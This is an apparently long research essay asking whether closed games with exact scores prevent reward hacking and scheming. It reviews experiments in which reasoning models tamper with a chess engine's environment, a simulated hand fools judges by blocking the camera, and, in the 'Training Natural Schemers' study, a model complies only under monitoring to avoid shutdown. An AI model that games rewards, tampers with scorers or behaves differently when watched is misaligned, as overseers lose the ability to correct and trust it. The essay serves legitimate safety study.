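| 50% | Honest | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | Honest | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 100% | Honest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Faking is an ordinary scoring exploit when no tasks are checked, and blind search can find it. If every task is checked, faking never helps the agent. Knowledge of the judge is most useful when only some tasks are checked, because the agent then does best by treating checked and unchecked tasks differently. A closed game is like one of the first two cases because its evaluator applies the same rule to everything the agent does, which leaves only the question of whether that rule is a good one.

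The agent in this example needs only a cue that correlates with checking, such as a word that appears more often in checked tasks. It doesn't need to understand what a judge is. If the cue is right 80% of the time, both when the judge is checking and when it isn't, an agent that relies on it earns 0.7. If the cue is right only 60% of the time, the agent earns 0.6, the same as if it always worked honestly. The formula therefore shows when information about the evaluator can increase reward, but an agent may get that increase from a simple habit, without a model of its trainer. The experiments with real judges, discussed next, face the same ambiguity.

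The formula also leaves out the speed of learning. Suppose an agent that explores blindly has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a certain bug in each episode, and an agent that knows how programmers make mistakes has a 1 in 100 chance. In a run of 1,000 episodes, the blind agent has about a 10% chance of finding the bug, and the informed agent is almost certain to find it. V could still be 0, because both agents could eventually reach the same best policy.

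Knowledge of this kind has helped people, including the researchers who wrote the Brute to memorize Atari games. A network that starts from random weights and receives only pixels has no obvious way to acquire it. A language model could acquire it from the large amount of code and many bug reports it has read, so a value of 0 is less reassuring for such a model.

### The organisms that played dead

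One case in the collection by Lehman and colleagues seems not to fit the distinction. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional random mutations. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so replicate faster. To study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, Ofria needed to stop them from improving their replication rate.

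His system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it; otherwise, it returned the mutant to the population. Replication rates stayed level at first, as he expected, and then began to rise.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop replicating, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

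Ofria changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed could then replicate faster. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, as the experiment ran, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

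The organisms look like training-gamers, or even schemers, in what they did when the evaluator was absent. They behaved one way under test and another way outside it, which let them survive in a form the experimenter was trying to eliminate. Their behavior looks like an ordinary exploit on the other points. They needed to detect a pattern in their inputs, not to know what a test was. Selection produced the behavior by removing the mutants that lacked it, and Lehman and colleagues note that evolution has no foresight or intention. The organisms also could not have responded to an announcement that the test had changed.

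Behavior that depends on evaluation isn't enough to show that an agent models its trainer. Better evidence would be the same behavior in an unfamiliar kind of evaluation, because an agent that understood why it was being tested might recognize a new test the first time it met one. The organisms' trick depended on particular inputs. They later got around the randomized test without recognizing it, using a method that relied on chance but often worked.

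The value-of-information formula fits the first stage well. K, whether the organism is under test, varies, and the best behavior depends on it. No person judged the organisms individually, which shows that removing human judges doesn't make the value of information zero. Ofria's automatic test created the incentive because it penalized behavior that was advantageous elsewhere, and because the organisms could recognize the test from its inputs.

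AlphaGo Zero also used an automatic test, in which each new network had to beat the best one so far over 400 games. Training rewarded winning in every other game too, so a network would have gained nothing by playing differently in the test. Its input also didn't show which games were tests.

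## What changes when a human judge or a reachable score is added

In several experiments, researchers kept an Atari game or a simulated robot nearly the same but changed how the reward was determined. This tests the claim about closed games more directly than comparing Go with Atari does, because fewer other things change.

### Opponents and overseers

Adding human players to a game doesn't necessarily add an overseer. Suppose DeepMind had trained AlphaZero against paid human players, from beginners to experts, instead of against itself. The players would affect what the program learned, but it would not be trained to imitate them, take their advice or please them. It would learn to exploit weaknesses in their play, perhaps with strange strategies they had never considered.

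The players would find it hard to teach the program anything else. If they wanted it to play cautiously, they would have to wait for it to make a cautious move and then start losing on purpose. This would have no effect in positions where the program was already certain to win, because its chance of winning could not rise. They would also struggle to reward a move that was only fairly cautious, or a style that takes many moves to show. A person who compares two clips of play can pick the more cautious one.

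Information about people would still be useful in this imagined training. If the program could recognize a player who often fell for a certain trap, it could set that trap and win more often, much as KataGo's adversary benefited from predicting KataGo's moves. But the rules would still determine the winner, and a player who disliked the program's methods could not take away its +1. Training therefore breaks the "no overseer" condition if it uses people's judgments of the program, but not if people are only its opponents.

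### Atari and robots with human judges

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the scores of seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks with human judgments. Their agents never received the real score. Instead, three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent played, and a reinforcement learning method adjusted its policy toward higher rewards from a reward model.
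2. The software selected pairs of clips from that play, each one to two seconds long. A person marked which clip was better, called it a tie, or marked the pair as impossible to compare.
3. Training adjusted the reward model to predict the person's choices.

The reward model gives a number to every step of a clip. If these numbers add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

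P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, P is about 73%. Training reduces −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. This value is about 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a wrong prediction leads to a larger correction. Because people occasionally make mistakes even when the difference is clear, the team assumed that a tenth of the choices were random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

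People compared 700 pairs of clips for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, so the judges saw roughly half a percent of the about 50 million steps that the agents played and the reward model scored.

Besides the evaluator, the team changed a few details of the tasks. Atari games display the score, so they covered it with a black patch to keep it out of the networks' input. They also withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of a game, which would have revealed what to avoid. In the robot tasks, they dropped the penalty for effort because torque isn't visible in a video.

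To separate the effect of human judges from the effect of the reward model, Christiano and colleagues also used a synthetic judge, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the real formula. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a task called Ant, where they did clearly better. For Ant, people were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this seems to have guided learning better than the formula's bonus for staying upright.

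These results partly reflect how simple the judging was. People judging the hopper were instructed to look first at whether its center moved to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker. These criteria are close to the formula that their judgments replaced.

The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agents came close to true-score training in Pong and Beam Rider, but they never matched it in Breakout or Space Invaders. With human labels, the Q*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels outperformed the comparison agent trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. The team ran each task only once with human labels, so small differences between human and synthetic judges mean little.

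Judges could also ask for behavior that no existing score covered. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. The announcement of the work, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), compares this with a reward formula that took two hours to write and produced a less elegant flip. In Enduro, agents learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. A human judge can therefore bring measured success closer to intended success, even though the absence of such a judge is claimed to be a safeguard in closed games.

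### A hand in front of the camera

Judges also make mistakes that an agent can exploit. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

OpenAI describes this as a policy that tricks the evaluators, but the robot did not need to know it had evaluators. Some hand positions look like a grasp on flat video. If people preferred those clips, the reward model would learn to reward those positions, and training would make them more common. The same process led the arm in the Lego experiment to flip its brick, though the fault there was in the reward formula rather than in what the judges could see.

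With a human judge, an agent can therefore earn reward from human errors, which was impossible in Go. This doesn't necessarily mean that knowing about the judge earns it more reward. If the camera stayed in the same place throughout training, its position was fixed, like reward clipping in Bowling, and an agent could adapt to it by trial and error. Unlike the judge in the earlier example, who checked only half the tasks, the reward model scored every step the same way, whether or not a person later saw the clip. Behaving well only in the selected clips would therefore not have earned more reward under the current model.

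The selected clips affected later versions of the reward model. In principle, an agent could have behaved in ways that trained the model to reward something easy, but the training method gave agents almost no incentive to do this. In the Atari runs, each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 1%, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for about 0.00004 of its full value. Noticeably changing a model trained on thousands of comparisons would probably take much longer than 1,000 steps. A system that gave more weight to distant rewards could have a reason to try to influence the reward model.

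### A reward model with nobody correcting it

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from clips of early play, and was then used to score behavior unlike anything in those clips.

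Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents normally began by imitating human demonstrations, then trained on a reward model that kept learning from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a synthetic judge based on the game score made these comparisons. The team then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent from scratch on its rewards.

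The new agent did not do significantly better than before in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. In these games, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose dramatically during training, while the agent's true score fell sharply. Ibarz and colleagues plot this divergence for one training run in each of the three games.

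The loopholes came partly from mistimed rewards. The reward models tracked the true score fairly well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. Suppose a model rewarded the agent for approaching a treasure instead of collecting it. The total reward over a normal game would look right, but an agent could earn more by approaching the treasure repeatedly without taking it. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is than another. A judge gives the same answer when comparing 11 points with 10 as when comparing 100 with 10, so the model can learn the difference only from other clips with scores in between.

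Once the reward model was frozen, rewards came from a fixed program and nobody judged the play, as in ordinary Atari training. The exploits then got worse. While a judge was still giving feedback, exploits caused only temporary drops in score, because once an exploit became common, the judge could correct the inexact score by marking the exploit as bad in new comparisons.

The remedy is weak against rare exploits because the software picked clips at random. If an exploit appears in one clip in 1,000, then 6,800 comparisons of two clips each contain only about 14 examples of it. An agent that understood this could keep its exploit rare enough to avoid correction. Ofria's digital organisms survived his randomized test in a similar way, by performing the forbidden tasks only some of the time. Nothing suggests that the Atari agents kept exploits rare to avoid correction, but human feedback gives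 an agent a use for knowledge of its trainer that a fixed score doesn't.

Ibarz and colleagues also compared their normal method with the same algorithm trained on the true score. The table gives average game scores.

| Game | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
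| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

True-score training did better in seven of the nine games, but it had far more information, since the judge gave feedback on less than 1% of the play. The low score in Seaquest has a separate cause. The player controls a submarine that must surface for air, and the trainers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty. The agent gained more from the extra shooting time than it lost from the penalty, so it never learned to surface.

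With human judges, agents found ways to earn reward that the synthetic judge had not offered. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. The judges also mislabeled between 5% and 10% of the comparisons, though this did little harm in most games.

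*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that inputs that fool a neural network could also fool a reward model into giving high rewards. Better reward models could in principle close such loopholes, but whether they can in practice is, according to the paper, one of the biggest open questions about the approach and possibly its greatest weakness.

Later research suggests that stronger training makes the problem worse. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that reward hacking increases with stronger optimization against an imperfect measure. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner gave language models tasks in eight settings where unintended actions could earn a high score. Every model took such actions at non-negligible rates in most settings.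 Training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate substantially, while letting them reason for longer raised it only slightly. These tests concern flawed task specifications in general, not reward models trained on human judgments, so they are only indirect evidence about what would happen to a frozen reward model today.

### Where the score is kept

In all the experiments so far, the agent could influence its reward only through its behavior in the game. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that even an abstract quantity like a board game's score has to be computed somewhere, by a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with the sensor and give itself a high score. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about task specifications in general. An agent in a sealed simulator cannot affect how its task is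 specified, but an agent in the real world might, because the specification is stored on a computer or in someone's head.

Simulators aren't always sealed either. In some versions of a Super Mario game, a certain sequence of button presses lets the player run arbitrary code. An agent that found the sequence could in theory give itself any score. Limiting an agent to a few buttons therefore protects the score only if the game's code has no such bug. This also makes the unexplained million-point bug in Q*bert harder to classify.

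In 2025, the AI company Keen Technologies built a physical Atari setup that reads the score through a camera. The Arcade Learning Environment reads the score from memory, so lighting and focus don't affect it. If the camera system misreads a digit, the agent gets a false reward, as could happen in Universe. An agent that can only move the joystick can't interfere with the camera. But if it controlled a freely moving robot arm, it could raise its reward by holding a card with a large number in front of the camera.

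*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these two kinds of interference. An agent can change the function that computes the reward, as in the Super Mario case, or corrupt the information that the function receives, as with the card.

Their example of a changed function is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. By mistake, the reward function starts out giving +1 per step for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits a square where a user stands, the user corrects both settings. Two other squares let the agent flip the settings itself. Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks:

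| What the agent does | Highest reward per step |
|---|---|
| Visits the user, then delivers the diamond | 1 |
| Avoids the user, then delivers the rocks | 2 |
| Sets both values to +1, then delivers everything | 3 |

An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will choose the third option if it has enough time. In another version, the function correctly counts the diamonds in view, but the agent can add fake ones, like someone taping small pictures to a camera lens.

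The argument requires that the agent can affect the reward function or its input, and that doing so raises the reward it receives. In Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams, the agent has no incentive to tamper with the reward function if no path leads from its actions through that function to its reward. If there is a path, the agent may have an incentive, but the diagram alone can't establish that it does. For example, if the function already gives every situation the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by tampering with it.

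This supports the sealed-scorer condition for closed games, where no such path normally exists. The analysis also assumes that the agent learns in the same environment that computes its rewards. It describes which actions would be rewarded, but not whether a particular agent could discover them. Everitt and colleagues thought the agents of their time mostly could not seriously tamper.

One of their remedies is for an agent to evaluate its plans using its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to one that gives higher rewards. The result depends on whether the agent expects its reward function to change. In the grid, an agent that expects the user to change its settings avoids the user, because it would stop collecting rocks after the change. An agent that plans as if its settings will never change neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it collects diamonds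 once the user has corrected them.

The second design removes the agent's incentive to influence the settings if two assumptions hold. The settings must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend on the state of the world, not on the settings themselves. The first assumption fails if, for instance, other people can see the settings and the agent wants them to cooperate.

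Like a schemer, the agent that avoids the user protects its present goal from correction. But it does this by staying away from the overseer, whereas a schemer performs well in training. Its plan still depends on a fact about the person who can change it. Such a fact would not help a Go program, because no move it can make affects how anyone will retrain it.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers an idealized agent that must infer its goal from the rewards it receives. Such an agent can never be certain whether the reward is a signal of some other goal or is the goal itself.

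The Atari agent with a robot arm could suppose that its goal is a high score in the game or a high number in front of the camera. In ordinary play, the two hypotheses predict the same rewards. The agent could test them by holding a card with a high number up to the camera. If the reward matched the card, the camera hypothesis would fit everything the agent had seen. The designers meant the game, but no reward the agent has received rules out the camera hypothesis.

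Cohen and colleagues say that their argument requires a few assumptions about an advanced agent that plans in an unknown environment. *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a blog summary from Towards AI, describes two that matter for games. The agent must have a wide enough range of actions to make interference possible, and it must be good enough to beat weaker players, who may include the people protecting the reward, whenever a winning strategy exists. The summary notes that the first assumption doesn't hold for an AI limited to simple actions. The Pong agent also lacks a more basic requirement, a hypothesis about what its rewards mean, because it can play well without one.

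### Language models at chess

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the behavior of AI systems, tested how language models play chess when they have access to the computer running the game. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes the experiment, in which the models faced defeat by Stockfish, a very strong chess program.

In a substantial share of trials, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 interfered with the game or its environment instead of accepting a loss. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

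This looks more like tampering than a scoring exploit. The rules of chess give the right result for any position, provided the players reached it by legal moves. A player who changes the position in some other way corrupts the input to a correct scoring rule, much like the agent with fake diamonds. But strictly speaking, there was no reward to tamper with, because Palisade was testing finished models and not training them on the results.

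The experiment shows that an exact rule for who has won does not prevent cheating when the player can reach the system that applies the rule. It doesn't show that the models were scheming, because a model aiming only to win the game would have had enough reason to interfere, even with no plan to gain power later and no concern about its training.

The chess experiment differed from AlphaZero's games in both the environment, which was no longer closed, and the player. AlphaZero had encountered only board positions, while the language models had learned from large amounts of text, including text about computers, and could understand a description of their situation. Given access to the same computer, AlphaZero would have known nothing about files. It might have found a way to interfere through trial and error, but only if its training had included such actions and rewarded the results.

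The language models in Palisade's test had similar access to the game, but the reasoning models interfered without a hint and the others did not. This suggests that differences between models matter even when the scorer is within reach, and it fits Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models exploit their tasks more often. A language model that could only submit legal moves to a secure chess server could not interfere at all, but that would show only that the restriction worked, not that the model had become less inclined to cheat. To find out whether a closed environment affects the goals an agent learns, researchers would have to train the same kind of model in closed and open environments and then test both where cheating was possible.

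## Whether an exact score rules out scheming

An agent that plays a sealed game for an exact score has no scorer to tamper with and no faulty rule to exploit, but it could still play well for several reasons. For example, three equally skilled Go programs trained by AlphaGo Zero's method could have different goals. The first might want to win. The second might want the +1 that comes with a win, and would lose on purpose if losses earned the +1 instead. The third might want something unrelated to Go, such as control over many computers, and win because it expects training to change its goals if it loses. In Carlsmith's terms, these are a training saint, a terminal training-gamer and a schemer.

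If all three choose the same moves, their games end the same way and they earn the same reward. If their networks also produce the same p and v in every position, the first two terms of AlphaGo Zero's training loss are equal too. Only the third term, c‖θ‖², depends directly on the weights, so it slightly penalizes a network for extra ones. Suppose the schemer's plans take up 1,000 extra weights, each of size 0.01. With c = 0.0001, they add 0.0001 × 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.00001 to the loss. Raising v from 0.60 to 0.61 in a position that the player goes on to win lowers the loss by about 0.008, roughly 800 times as much.

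The score therefore doesn't distinguish the three players. In Go, knowing about the trainer earns no extra reward, so training gives a program no incentive to become the schemer. But a program that was already a schemer would lose almost no reward by scheming. Whether an exact score protects against scheming then depends on whether such a program could arise.

### What deceptive alignment requires

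*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes how a system that has learned an unwanted goal could protect that goal by scoring well until the threat of modification has passed. The paper calls this deceptive alignment.

Its example, which Carlsmith reproduces, is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A in as few steps as possible, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and training can modify it only after the first and second. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the remaining three.

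This grid is a closed game with an exact score, and nobody judges the robot's moves. The deception works because the example assumes the robot knows all these facts.

The example may also overstate the benefit of deception, because in it a single visit to B replaces the robot's goal completely. Real updates are usually small. In the toy version of Pong, one point moved a probability from 50% to about 51.25%. Suppose it took k visits to B to change the robot's goal, and the robot had n runs left after training. A robot that never pretended would get k visits to B, provided training lasted that long, and one that pretended throughout training would get n, so pretending would get the robot more visits only if n were larger than k.

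According to the paper, deceptive alignment requires three things:

1. The system has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
2. It can represent the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

A system has no reason to care how training changes it unless it has a lasting goal. It also has no reason to sacrifice anything now if it doesn't know about the selection, and it gains nothing by waiting if it expects the threat of being changed to last forever.

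Go training gives a program no particular reason to acquire a lasting goal. Every game starts from an empty board, and only the weights carry over to the next. According to the paper, lasting goals are most likely when good performance requires planning across episodes. Carlsmith is less sure that training has to encourage them, since goals may not have time limits by default. An AI trained to collect gold coins might learn to want coins over all time, because this earns as much as wanting them only in the current episode if the AI never has to choose between coins now and coins later. The AI might also measure time in simulated steps, which he suspects would make its goals more likely to extend past the episode.

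Carlsmith points out that trainers can work against a lasting goal before an AI understands its training. They can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more later and penalize it for accepting. But Go includes no such offer. So although a closed game doesn't encourage a lasting goal, it gives trainers little opportunity to find and remove one.

A system in a closed game would find it much harder to learn about its training. A program that forecasts technology stocks might read about its situation if its input included news about AI, but AlphaZero's input contained only facts about the game. Training can also build in information about the objective when that information raises the score, and a system could in principle learn how its weights change in the same way it learns any other regularity. But AlphaZero's network carried no memory from one game to the next, so it had no record of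 those changes to learn from. The paper mentions that a system might also work out that something had selected it by asking why it receives certain tasks or why it is so well suited to them. That might take a much more advanced system.

A network can't easily learn by trial and error that training will end, because any experience from after the end comes too late to change its weights. It would have to infer this or start with a general assumption that nothing lasts forever. Even a network that wrongly believed training was about to end could behave deceptively.

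A program that starts with random weights and trains only on a closed game such as Go therefore lacks most of the knowledge that deceptive alignment requires. A language model learning the same game would already have that knowledge, because its earlier training data includes text about training and about companies that release finished models.

### Goals that a correct score leaves open

The robot on the grid had the wrong corner as its goal from the start, but agents can also learn an unintended goal from a correct score, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their experiments include the one with keys and boxes that Ngo and colleagues recount, but the best known uses a platform game called CoinRun.

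In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a version in which the coin is the only source of reward and a level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or uses up 1,000 timesteps. Langosco and colleagues also rewarded only the coin, giving 10 points for it. A program generated a wide variety of levels for training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the team put the coin in random places the agent could reach.

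The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so it had kept its skills. Further tests suggested that it had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall. In training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always happened together, so pursuing either goal earned the same score. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such substitutes when they are simpler to learn than the real goal or give more frequent feedback.

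A success rate can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The difference could come entirely from the agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied levels corrected the agent's goal without changing the score. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to train an agent that could find them anywhere.

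Variety didn't always work so easily. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. It still relied on the location when the team placed the cheese at random spots near the corner, and stopped only when the cheese could appear across quite a large area. Random placement meant that reaching the cheese and going to the corner could earn different scores, but at first the difference was too small to change what the agent did.

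In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. In testing, the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with either goal.

Pong contains a similar ambiguity. The game's code moves the computer opponent's paddle toward the height of the ball with a slight delay, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation above 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They noticed the problem because some of their agents chose moves with a readable decision tree, which compared the heights of the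 two paddles and largely ignored the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested, from experiments with its own version of Pong, that agents might use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue.

To check, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The ball was still visible, but both the decision-tree agents and ordinary neural networks fell to about the level of random play. The networks had seemed to be playing sensibly before, because maps of which parts of the screen influenced them had highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the team removed the opponent from the decision-tree agents' input and retrained them, those agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

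In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts across 17 Atari games. They changed values in the console's memory to create about 30 variations, most of which should make the game no harder for a person. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels toward the agent. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stop moving.

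Every type of agent they tested scored much lower on average across the variations, although one type stayed above human level. The agents had trained with sticky actions, which make memorized routines unreliable but don't prevent this kind of shortcut. The team also had 128 people each practice one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and a variation, and these people adapted far better than the agents did.

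Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong result as goal misalignment, but it fits Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization poorly. The CoinRun agent kept playing well but pursued something other than the coin. The Pong agent could hardly hit the ball once the clue it relied on had disappeared, which looks more like a loss of skill than a different goal. Pong therefore shows that a correct score does not determine the method an agent learns, and CoinRun is the better evidence that it does not determine the goal either.

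The CoinRun agent also did nothing to hide its goal. It ran past the coin at the first opportunity, as we would expect under the deceptive alignment argument if a system has the wrong goal but doesn't know about training. If the agent had known about training and cared about reaching the right-hand end in later levels, it would have had a reason to collect misplaced coins until training ended.

### A reward that did not favor scheming

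In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied a system that did know about oversight. They trained Kimi K2.6, a language model with publicly available weights, on office-style tasks. These weren't closed games, since the model could read files and follow written instructions. However, software calculated the reward mainly from what the model had done, and every training episode was monitored. A model that always followed the rules would therefore get the same reward as one that followed them only when monitored, just as the three Go players would.

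Before this training, the team gave the model four traits that they think ordinary training could produce:

- It wants to help people as much as possible over time, and values its own continued operation only because it allows further help.
- It treats rules as facts with consequences, not as obligations.
- It acts on likely outcomes instead of worst cases.
- It knows how to tell whether anyone is monitoring it.

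The material for this was 11,298 synthetic documents, about 22 million tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by 718 examples of tasks. None of it showed the model behaving differently when someone was watching. To teach the model about monitoring, the team wrote 40 pairs of examples. In each pair, a file listed monitoring as on in one example and off in the other, and the model took the same actions in both.

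The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful. In the sales task, the model had to steer every customer to a paid plan, even though the free plan suited them. In the typecheck task, it had to skip a check for programming errors for users who weren't paying customers. In the sandbag task, it had to pass questions about certain topics to a weaker model. A file showed whether a reviewer was present, and according to the company's policy document, a violation found in a review could halt the deployment.

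The main measure was how often the model followed the rule under monitoring minus how often it did so without monitoring. The table gives this gap in percentage points, averaged over four training runs per task. It also shows how often the model's written reasoning treated compliance under monitoring as a way to avoid the consequences of being caught.

| Task | Gap before | Gap after | Such reasoning before | Such reasoning after |
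|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 95 | 11% | 99–100% |
| Typecheck | 1 | 61 | 2% | 97–99% |
| Sandbag | 18 | 43 | 26% | 92–99% |

Knowing about the monitor earned no extra reward during this training, because monitoring was always on. The gap grew anyway, so the absence of a reward for such reasoning doesn't guarantee that training won't change it.

The model's initial behavior helps explain why. In the sales task, it at first followed the rule in only 9.9% of monitored episodes and never in unmonitored ones. In 71% of the monitored episodes where it complied, it reasoned that a violation might get it shut down and prevent it from helping future customers. The reward made compliance more common, and Mitrani Hadida and colleagues think that reinforcement learning tends to amplify whatever motive already lies behind the rewarded behavior. Because most of the compliance available to reinforce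 came from this concern about shutdown, the reward could amplify it without favoring it over other motives.

To see what the traits contributed, the team trained a control model that had received only the 100 examples about monitoring, not the other traits. After the same reinforcement learning, it showed no gap in the typecheck and sandbag tasks. In the sales task, its four runs ended with gaps of 39, 31, 12 and 6 points, all far smaller than the other model's. It reasoned mostly about following company policy in that task, and the gaps seem to have remained because it hadn't yet fully extended its compliance to unmonitored episodes. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that the implanted traits, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the effect.

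That conclusion is reasonable, but the control had far less training of any kind than the model with the traits. A control trained on 22 million tokens of neutral text would better show whether the content of the documents mattered or just their quantity.

Repeating the sales experiment with other language models gave mixed results. With Qwen3.8-27B, three of four runs ended with gaps of 96 to 100 points. The fourth had a gap of 13 points at step 4, when training would normally have stopped, but 87 by step 20. An examination of motives in two of these runs found that one model mostly reasoned about protecting its future ability to help, while the other mostly reasoned about following the policy. A larger Qwen model began with a gap of 31 points and ended with 25, so training preserved its behavior but didn't amplify it. The Nemotron models didn't reproduce the effect, and some of them rarely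 read the monitoring file.

Longer training sometimes reduced the gap. The team had decided to stop each run when monitored compliance stopped improving, but continued to 20 steps to see what would happen. In the sales task, the gap remained large. In the sandbag task, it shrank in all four runs and disappeared in two, because the model began to follow the rule even when it was not monitored. Twenty steps is a short run, so the gap might also disappear in the other runs with more training.

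The new behavior carried over between the three tasks, but not to a separate test in which the model summarized a spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace it. The model with the traits misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of cases before reinforcement learning and in about 5% to 8% afterwards, depending on the training task. The reason it gave was usually disruption to the people it served, not its own survival.

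The team made the effect more likely by picking traits that would lead to this behavior and by wording the requests in each task to elicit the reasoning they were looking for as often as possible. Other language models classified the reasoning, and the team hasn't yet checked those classifications against human judgments.

The behavior also fits Carlsmith's definition of scheming only loosely. The model reasoned about a reviewer who might shut down its deployment, not about training that might change its weights. It valued staying in operation as a way to help people, and showed little interest in power beyond that. Go would have no such reviewer. The experiment is still relevant to closed games because it shows that training can strengthen an unwanted motive the agent already has, even if the reward doesn't favor that motive, as long as it produces the right behavior.

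### Capable agents and the cost of scheming

A more general argument is that rewarding outcomes, including Atari points and wins at Go, would eventually lead a sufficiently capable agent to scheme. A reward based only on outward behavior can penalize only detected cheating, so training favors avoiding detection over not cheating. Another premise is that nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Go programs generally play better with more search, so a program with the goal of winning and an understanding of the outside world would benefit from more computers.

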